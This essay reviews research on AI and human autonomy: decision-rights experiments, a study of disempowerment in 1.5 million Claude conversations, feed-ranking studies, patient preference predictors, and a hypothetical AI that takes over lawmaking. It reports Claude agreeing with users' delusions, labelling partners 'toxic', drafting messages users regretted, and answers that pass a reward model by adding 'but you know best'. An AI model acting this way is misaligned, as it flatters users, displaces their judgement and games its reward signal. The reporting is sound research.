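None of this shows whether people value deciding for its own sake. They often keep control because they expect to choose better than anyone else would, and an accurate enough assistant would remove that reason. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, reports an experiment designed to separate the two motives.

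Participants in Zurich played a game in pairs. One player started with the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. She could keep this right or hand it to the other player, who stood to gain more from a different project. Before deciding, she stated the minimum effort he would have to put in for her to hand it over. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

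The researchers then turned both outcomes into lotteries with the same prizes and chances but no decision for anyone to make, and asked each player how much certain money she would accept in place of each lottery. Someone who cared only about the money should have valued the two equally. On average, players valued the lottery based on handing over the right 16.7% more than the one based on keeping it. They had therefore demanded more to give up the right than the money alone could justify, and Bartling and colleagues take the difference as a measure of how much they valued the right itself.

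The participants were risking modest sums, and the other player was a person with his own interests. They may have disliked being subject to someone else's will more than they enjoyed deciding, and a machine that served only them might bother them less. Still, the experiment suggests that Maya could lose something by having an assistant make her choices for her, even if it predicted every one correctly.

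Maya may value making her own decisions, but it doesn't follow that her authority to make them is just another preference. A system could estimate how much she values deciding, add that to her other preferences, and take over whenever the expected gain was larger. If she values deciding at £20 and the system could save her £30 on a flight, it would book the flight without asking. That might be a good bargain, and she might well accept it, but she would never get the chance to refuse because the system would have acted on its own estimate of what her right to decide was worth.

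## Observation of AI assistants and recommendation feeds in use

Companies keep records of how people use AI assistants and recommendation feeds, such as when someone asks a chatbot whether to text an ex or watches forty short videos on a train. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and the decisions are real. In experiments, however, researchers choose the questions and know what each participant said beforehand. Usage records rarely include what a person valued before using the system, so it is hard to tell whether the system served those values or replaced them.

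### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for herself.

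One example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly lead him to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might get the facts right but press him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs first. Or he might value the forest, ask the assistant to draft a public comment because he is short of time, and submit something that doesn't express his position.

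A transcript seldom shows what the user values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for these harms. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which does harm only if the doctor uses it against what the patient considers her own interest. They rated a conversation as having potential for distorted value judgements if the user handed moral judgements to Claude, and potential for distorted action if she handed over decisions or messages that involved her values. These criteria differ considerably from the definition of the harms. If a woman asks Claude whether she treated her sister badly, the conversation may get the same rating whether the answer is the one she would have reached alone or displaces her own view.

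AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which users showed malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what happened in each. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard with only four levels, since "moderate" counts as close enough to "severe".

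Severe potential was rare. The rate was 0.076% for distorted beliefs, or about one conversation in 1,300, and lower for value judgements and actions, though still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rates are small enough for rating errors to matter. If Opus wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

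The rates for each subject are more informative than the overall rate. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, so the overall rate would fall if more programmers used Claude, even if conversations on other subjects stayed the same.

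Users asked for what they got in most of these cases and seldom argued with any of it. Claude distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with what people already thought, and rarely by inventing things. At worst, it agreed with users who believed that strangers were spying on them or that they themselves were prophets. When people asked "am I wrong?" about a quarrel, it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. It also wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait first.

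### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look further back the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People talked to Claude more about personal subjects as the year went on, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a change in the models alone should have produced a jump. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles and asking for advice.

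The increase may also come from a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people have broken code to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The rated sample would then show a rise even if people used Claude the same way as before. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations and think several probably contributed.

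### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This was consistent across all three kinds of distortion and across subjects. A developer who trained a chatbot only to earn approval would therefore risk rewarding potentially harmful answers.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user's regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent lovers, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it. The summary of these cases paraphrases what users said, with lines such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

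Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted action received much less approval than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs received more than average, presumably because the users still held the beliefs. Approval therefore seems to fall only once people notice that something has gone wrong.

This is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it may appear. The researchers didn't track whether the same people who gave a thumbs up later felt regret. Low approval for the regretted actions was also almost guaranteed, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to find them. And many of the messages had ended in rejection or blocking. If a former boyfriend had replied warmly, the woman who sent Claude's words might have happily called them her own. Her regret may show that the message failed, that it didn't express her, or both.

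In the December conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which a user had actually adopted a distorted value judgement. They are right not to treat this as reassuring, because a man who has adopted Claude's verdict on his wife no longer holds the opinion that would have led him to object. Some of the rated conversations were flagged for this kind of harm and had low approval, but those too would mostly involve people who had noticed it. And since the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they would miss anyone who regretted a decision months later and never told Claude.

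Developers don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Another model labelled the answers that took over the user's judgement. The researchers then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the reward model neither penalised nor rewarded them much.

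That is better than expected from the thumbs data, but training against this reward model wouldn't reliably discourage such answers. The marking was also noisy. Sometimes two answers gave identical advice and only one passed, because it added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot could learn to add such a phrase and still decide for people.

### What feeds promote

A recommendation feed gives people fewer chances to object, because it learns mostly from what they do. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's feed showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten from the personalised feed, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent from accounts the person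 followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person, for every tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Users slightly preferred the personalised tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. But Milli and colleagues found that users rated the personalised political tweets 0.18 lower, and that these tweets were much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's own tests had shown that the personalised feed kept people on the site for longer, so the feed succeeded by the company's measure even though users said they liked its political tweets less.

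The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets by her own answers. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets per person, there may have been few civil ones from opponents to replace those removed. Still, a feed that gives people what they say they want can leave them hearing less from fellow citizens who disagree.

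Saying yes or no to a tweet is itself a quick reaction, and may reveal little about a person's values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 Americans' own accounts of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values that a language model detected in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The values common in posts from accounts that participants followed tended to be the ones they ranked highly, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts, the correlation was −0.15. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

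Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation needs a proper test, since the data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people. If it is correct, the problem is how the algorithm interprets what people do. When Maya argues with a cruel post about refugees because she cares about refugees, her reply expresses her values, but the algorithm treats it as a reason to show her more cruel posts.

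Both studies use the accounts people follow as a record of their deliberate choices, but the algorithm influences those choices too. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and became more likely to follow conservative accounts. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't measurably change.

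Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. The algorithm can therefore still influence what people see in a chronological feed long after they have turned it off.

Because feeds were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the algorithm changed people's opinions. It doesn't show whether the new opinions were their own. Someone who discovers a commentator through a recommendation and finds him convincing has changed her mind in a fairly ordinary way. On Christman's theory, it matters whether she would reject the opinion if she learned how she came by it, but the experiment didn't measure this.

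### Feeds that users can steer

People often don't use the controls their feeds give them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, suspected that people forget about them, so they built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks for preferences while people watch. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may ask whether she wants to avoid video games. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm adjusts to her preferences too.

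Eight people used this version for ten days. Seven others used a version that left them to state their preferences and start the adjustments themselves. Videos matching what people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the first group's feeds and 20% of the second's. The first group revised their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The second group made one revision in total, and one person in it forgot the system existed.

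Barua and colleagues accept that a study of fifteen people from a university can't establish much, but the result is evidence against assuming that people who don't use a settings page are content. The prompts also had limits, since people mostly named topics they wanted more or less of and seldom mentioned compulsive watching, perhaps because the extension asked them about whatever was on the screen. The choice-blindness experiments also give reason to wonder how many people would have thought of a preference if the extension hadn't suggested it.

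People can also feel more in control without getting a better feed. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people the same posts from an invented platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. The offer alone made people more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who were not offered it.

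In the largest of these field studies, researchers set the algorithms' goals. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election, with 9,386 participants. Some algorithms promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Users reported slightly fewer good experiences, and their wellbeing didn't change.

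A citizen might think it fair to give up a little enjoyment for a little less hostility. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and a platform that made the same change for everyone would be deciding a public question for its users.

### Values at work

People often use AI at work because their employer has installed it, and they may use it to make the same kind of judgement hundreds of times. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) are concerned that this kind of use can change people's values without their noticing. They hold that a change in values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it.

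Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses software to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the software is biased, she may act against her commitment to fairness without knowing it. Her values are still intact at that point, and an audit of the software could correct the problem. They worry more that after years of such shortlists, her idea of a strong candidate may come to match the software's, and an audit might then look wrong to her.

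Their evidence comes from shorter studies of related effects. In one, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took the AI away. In another, people used a writing assistant with a hidden slant to write about whether social media is good for society. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

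The second study is closer to the concern, since it involved opinions and people mostly didn't notice the influence. But a view about social media is easier to shift than a recruiter's sense of fairness, and the image study tested people only once after removing the AI. Buijsman and colleagues "postulate" the long-term change in values, and none of the studies they cite followed professionals long enough to observe one.

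There is more evidence that professionals lose skills. Financial staff who relied on decision software reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with such software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. People can lose a skill without their purposes becoming less their own. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The loss matters more if people need the skill to notice that their judgements have changed.

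An employer or regulator can also change what professionals do without changing what they value. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted. It can count painkillers bought for a pet against the owner. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. If they prescribe less out of fear, a researcher who sees only the prescriptions might wrongly conclude that they care less about pain.

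One design that Buijsman and colleagues recommend would make changes in judgement easier to detect. In a breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI examined the same scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. Because the radiologist never saw the AI's opinion first, her decisions remained a record of her own judgement. A hiring manager who ranked a few applicants each month before opening the software would have a similar record. After two years, she could look back and decide whether she liked how her rankings had changed.

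### Whether people want to defer

This may overstate how much it matters that people hand things over to AI. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference is not in itself disempowering or a problem, and that the high approval ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who hates writing difficult emails may be glad to let Claude write them and never regret it.

Some users describe their reliance on AI as a gain. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), by researchers at Google and the firm Gemic, is based on close study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked their continued use to being more able to act, and this often outweighed their worries about accuracy. The gains are those perceived by people who had kept using chatbots, so the study would be less informative about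 anyone who had stopped because the gains weren't real.

Asking an AI for help with small decisions may reflect a loss of self-government, or it may help a person carry out her own plans. Some of the heaviest users of Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first. The summary of these conversations includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone", and a person who struggles to organise a morning might use an assistant as someone else uses a list on the fridge, to do what she has already decided to do. The summary also describes users who couldn't make a decision without Claude and became distressed at the thought of losing access. A rating of "severe reliance" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of use.

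Surveys that ask what people would like to delegate in imagined situations can't settle this either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked mostly experienced AI users about everyday scenarios, cautions that their answers might change after they had lived with an agent's mistakes.

Asking people about delegation they have actually done would help. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users. Suppose Claude showed Maya every message it had written for her in a month, including the ones to her brother, and asked whether she wanted to continue. A yes after reading them would be much better evidence of a wish to defer than thirty thumbs up. A yes would be less convincing from someone who had told Claude that she couldn't think for herself, since she might say it only out of fear of stopping.

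## A case in medicine: predicting what incapacitated patients would choose

Maya can read a month of messages and say whether she wants her assistant to keep writing them, but a patient in a coma can't say what treatment they want. Studies that Funer and Hempeler cite suggest that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important treatment decision comes up. Somebody else then has to decide, and bioethicists disagree about whether a computer should help by predicting what the patient would have chosen.

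*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. The lack of oxygen severely injured her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

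### The order of standards

Doctors and relatives are supposed to look first for wishes the patient expressed while she was competent, ideally in an advance directive. If they find none that apply to the decision, they use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what she would have chosen, based on her values, past choices and remarks. If they know too little about her for that, or if she was never competent, they act in her *best interests*, which means choosing what a reasonable person would think benefits her most.

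*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two elements of substituted judgment. One is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to. The other is the moral claim that others ought to do what she would have decided. A predictor can help only with the factual question. The usual defence of the moral claim is that it respects the person the patient was when she could still decide, but many *surrogates*, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, don't seem to act on that claim. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's wellbeing than to her preferences.

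### How well relatives guess

Researchers usually test surrogates on hypothetical cases. They ask someone who is still competent whether she would want, say, a ventilator after a major stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, nearly all about treatment to save or prolong life. The systematic review of those studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), found that surrogates get about a third of the choices wrong, a figure that both sides of this debate quote. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study of 50 pairs in which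 it was associated with much better predictions.

The two-thirds figure may overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. A study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Substituted judgment matters most for people like those five, because doctors would give everyone else the treatment they wanted even without a surrogate.

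### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor based on population data. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical medical situations and record characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education. They would then fit a statistical model that relates these characteristics to preferences, and doctors would enter a patient's characteristics to get a prediction. Rid and Wendler thought the prediction could start a discussion, serve as a default unless the surrogate objects, or, in its strongest role, hold unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

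Earp, Rid, Wendler and others later proposed a personalised version, the P4. Its developers would *fine-tune* a general language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised body of text. They would use the patient's own emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers, or transcripts of her conversations with doctors. The result would be a digital twin that doctors could question. Most women of S's age and background might refuse artificial feeding, but a model trained on S's writing might predict that she would want it.

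Nobody has yet shown that a model like this works for incapacitated patients. The most cited prototype uses survey data rather than anything a patient has written. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (NEJM AI, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. Accuracy was as high as 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. That comparison is good evidence, since models and partners faced the same question about the same people, but it covers only one decision.

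Language models have reached similar accuracy on easier material. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the choices of 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and was right about 70% of the time. In a further test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether such models could predict how patients differ. The surrogates in the stroke study had the same weakness.

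Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, hope for about 85% accuracy, citing the interview-based digital twins built by Park and colleagues. But that figure is adjusted for how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. Without the adjustment, the twins were right about 69% of the time, roughly as often as relatives are on medical questions.

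### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Critics of the population-based predictor objected that it would ignore everything S thought and cared about. It might correctly predict that she would refuse feeding, but the prediction would be based on what most young women like her would choose, not on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who went on to help build the Swiss prototype, replied that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding her personal reasoning, and that a language model can't do this.

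In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with poor odds, even if nobody knows why. They add that a model's output can include reasons that people can check. For example, it might cite a 1990 email to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

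Knowing only what Grandpa would want is enough while circumstances stay the same. But if he would refuse treatment for fear of bankrupting his family, and insurance turns out to cover everything, his preference is misleading without the reason behind it. The email would help if it exists and the family reads it. A language model can also write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

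The philosopher Ben Schwan raises a more troublesome question: should the system predict what the patient would actually choose, or what best fits her values? Earp and colleagues opt for her values. If a morbid fear of needles once stopped a patient from agreeing to a drip, they see no reason to withhold the drip now that she is unconscious. That seems right about needles, but opting for values means that the accuracy figures above measure the wrong thing. Researchers counted a prediction as correct when it matched people's choices, including choices that came from a phobia.

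Somebody also has to decide whether a patient's refusal expresses her values or only her fears. One doctor in a survey of 400 German anaesthetists and internists observed that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate" (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*). Killmister's example of Sally, who regards her fear of flying as part of who she is, seems to support this view.

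### How the decision is reached

S might want her husband to decide for her even if he would get it wrong and a computer would get it right. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the few studies of whether people want these predictors used. In one, 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were against it. In another, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. The surrogates' objections included the worry that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment.

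Earp and colleagues propose that the model should also predict these *process preferences*, such as how much say S would want her family to have. But predicting that S would accept predictions can't justify using the model, just as Maya's assistant couldn't give itself permission by predicting that she would grant it. The surveys can't justify using it for S either, since she could be among the 15%. However, a hospital that never uses a predictor also imposes a process on the larger number of people who would have wanted it to use one. The best it can do is choose a rule openly and let people register an objection while they are well.

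The family may find a prediction hard to resist, especially if it comes as a percentage. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might make them notice that grief or money is influencing them. It might also make them stop objecting. When Benzinger and colleagues asked the German doctors about risks, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions and 55 mentioned that doctors, particularly inexperienced ones, might rely too much on the tool. Only three saw no risks. Of the same doctors, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones.

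### Records that misrepresent the patient

People present themselves online as they want others to see them, and may hide opinions that would get them into trouble. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that a formal conversation about future care also encourages people to present themselves selectively. With her family in the room, a patient may stress her faith and her family and say little about wanting her freedom. Some people are more open online than in person. The proposal would also let patients exclude sources, such as posts from more than a decade ago.

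Medical records also have problems, though these don't make the posts any more reliable. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records agreed with their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders would reproduce the hospital's mistakes in its predictions of what patients want.

### Testing a prediction nobody can confirm

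If S dies, nobody will find out whether she would have made the same decision. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her so much that her new opinion is a poor guide to her old one. Earp and colleagues concede that no method avoids this problem. They propose comparing predictors with relatives on hypothetical cases, and studying people who are close to losing capacity, whose preferences researchers could record just beforehand.

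The comparison is fair, but it measures both against what people say about a future they can only imagine, and those answers can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review suggesting that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life care preferences unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI proxy to make resuscitation decisions for them. Over five scenarios, nine of them revised at least one preference they had given it. One remarked that "minute nuances" could change the choice.

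Some of these changes may be improvements. One of the German doctors pointed out that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A predictor could therefore match a healthy woman's answer perfectly and still be wrong about what she would want after the accident. Her husband could make the same mistake, and so could she when writing her own directive. Tests using hypothetical scenarios can show whether the model or the husband better predicts her answers, but not how often either would be right in a real treatment decision.

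### Quoting the patient instead

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. In her example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

Suppose that a month earlier Alice messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A model trained on her messages might well predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could just read the message. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning tends to remove that context.

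If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a prediction, using patterns in other people's text. Perhaps people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The prediction will look so personal that nobody will be able to distinguish it from the one based on her message.

Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. For most of her life, Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. Recently she has told a friend that she has doubts, but she fears her family's judgement and still tells them it is a sin. The model will tend to repeat whatever she said most often.

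Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which searches the same records and returns Alice's exact words, for and against treatment, each with its date, source and a link. Her relatives and doctors then decide how much weight to give each statement. This is more honest but reduces privacy, because a search for Alice's views on ventilators might also reveal an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

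The bioethicist Marco Annoni would object to both tools, because he thinks respecting a patient's autonomy requires a preference she expressed through an act of self-determination. Most messages aren't such acts, but Marchegiani replies that some are, such as a long exchange with a friend in which someone concludes that she wants to donate her organs. I think this is half right, because the woman has made up her mind but hasn't yet told anyone to act on her decision. Buchanan and Brock thought that telling someone to act was what made a directive more than evidence.

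### Combining weak evidence

Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out the case in which Alice left many small clues but no statement worth quoting. For example, she once turned down an operation because of the long recovery, and she wrote that her grandmother's last year in a nursing home was no life. Suppose there are five independent clues like these, each 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse life support as among those who would accept it. If the odds were even to begin with, one clue raises the probability that Alice would refuse to 60%, and all five raise it to 88% (odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1). No single message would have shown this, and a family reading thousands of them might never put the clues together, so a model that did would be neither unnecessary nor unhelpful.

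This calculation assumes that the five things Alice wrote are independent evidence. If she wrote them all in the week after visiting her grandmother, they may reflect one bad week, and the true figure could be close to 60%. The ratio of one and a half can also only come from studying other people, so Marchegiani could fairly say that this brings back the population-based predictor.

But the same is true of her own tool. In her sample output for Alice, the evidence against life-sustaining treatment includes Alice's registration as an organ donor, and the evidence for it includes an email telling a colleague that faith is a big part of who she is. Neither mentions life support, so they count as evidence only if we assume something about what donors and religious people usually want. A husband interpreting his wife's remarks makes the same kind of assumption, usually without noticing. Since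 we use what we know about other people to weigh the clues Alice left, individual and population evidence differ only in degree.

The dilemma therefore doesn't rule out prediction in principle, but it is still a strong objection to the fine-tuned model that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024. Nobody can trace that model's answer to particular clues or check whether it treated five clues from the same bad week as independent evidence. The experiments by Ahn and colleagues also give little reason to expect that language models are good at combining clues in this way.

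A hospital could use both methods and present the results separately. It could show the family Alice's own words with their sources, and on another page give a forecast with its error rate and the information it was based on. The separate page would keep anyone from mistaking the forecast for something Alice had said, and the family would know to discount it if it came mostly from her age and sex.

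### Stating wishes in advance

Funer and Hempeler want fewer patients to end up in Alice's position. They think digital tools could do more good by helping people decide beforehand than by predicting their choices, though they don't oppose predictors. Doctors often lack the time to discuss future care or don't know when to raise it, and the documents patients write are often vague or impossible to find in an emergency. Funer and Hempeler describe websites that prepare patients before an appointment, an app that simulates future states of health and helps users record what they would want, and alerts that remind doctors to start the conversation.

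Earp and colleagues are less hopeful, because decades of promoting advance directives have had limited success. They cite a 2021 summary of the research that found no evidence that planning ahead influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler admit that the record is mixed and conclude that the tools need to be better. The poor record is a serious problem for anyone who expects directives to make prediction unnecessary soon, but it doesn't give a prediction the same standing as a directive that reaches the doctor and fits the case.

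Prediction could also help people write directives. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a personalised predictor could draft a directive, which the person would edit or approve while she still could. Funer and Hempeler see a place for using forecasts this way, to prompt people to think about what they want. The P4's developers have also moved in this direction. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* now describes it as a "patient co-pilot" that learns from a person's choices in different scenarios, shows which values each recommendation is based on, and points out inconsistencies. Agreement between an early prototype and its participants was 86.7%.

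As in the choice-blindness experiments, participants may have accepted answers that weren't their own, and people can easily sign a form that has already been filled in. A doctor using such a tool should ask the patient for her own view before showing her the draft.

If she approves it, the model's inference becomes her instruction. Doctors should then follow it because she decided on it, even if she had to correct half the answers in the model's first draft. She could also authorise the model to answer questions that her directive doesn't cover, and name someone who can overrule it. The model's prediction would then have whatever authority she delegated to it.

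### When nobody can ask

S has given no such permission, but consulting a prediction wouldn't take a decision away from her, because she can't make one. Her husband and her parents are also inferring what she would want, and they can't avoid the choice by waiting, because the feeding continues while they wait. Accuracy matters more for S than for Maya, because the values S had when she was well can influence what happens to her only through somebody's estimate of them. If a model really were better at estimating them than her family, her family would need a good reason to ignore it. Earp and colleagues still want relatives and doctors to be responsible for the decision, which seems right, since S's parents can't hold a model to account.

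An accurate prediction could also be useful to people who reject substituted judgment. Refolo and colleagues point out that a person's preferences are often strong evidence of what is good for her. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defends predictors as an aid to judging a patient's best interests.

All this depends on the patient being unable to decide, and incapacity is often temporary or partial. A delirious man may be lucid in a few days, and if his operation can wait, his doctors should wait and ask him. A woman with dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of surgery but still able to show that the oxygen mask terrifies her. Earp and colleagues agree that such attitudes can deserve consideration in their own right, regardless of what she would have said ten years ago.

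If Maya were unconscious after a crash, her assistant's records might be among the best evidence of what she would want, and her doctors would have good reason to look at them. Once she woke up and could think clearly, they would have to ask her, even if predictions from those records were as accurate as before. She can also still decide for herself when she is only busy. If her brother invites her to dinner while she is in a meeting until four, the assistant can ask her at four.

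## Theories of collective self-government and an inferred public will

An assistant can ask its user what she wants for dinner, but no government can ask fifty million people about every clause of every bill. Voters choose between a few candidates every few years, so the winners learn little about voters' views on particular laws and have to guess the rest. A system that had learned everyone's political preferences could replace this guesswork and enact whichever law seemed the best compromise between them.

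Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines how a country might come to be governed this way. Experts build an AI called Landru, which designs laws using data about the whole population. Its proposals are so good that politicians start copying them. When one politician ignores its advice, with bad results, the outraged public votes in a referendum to hand all policy over to Landru.

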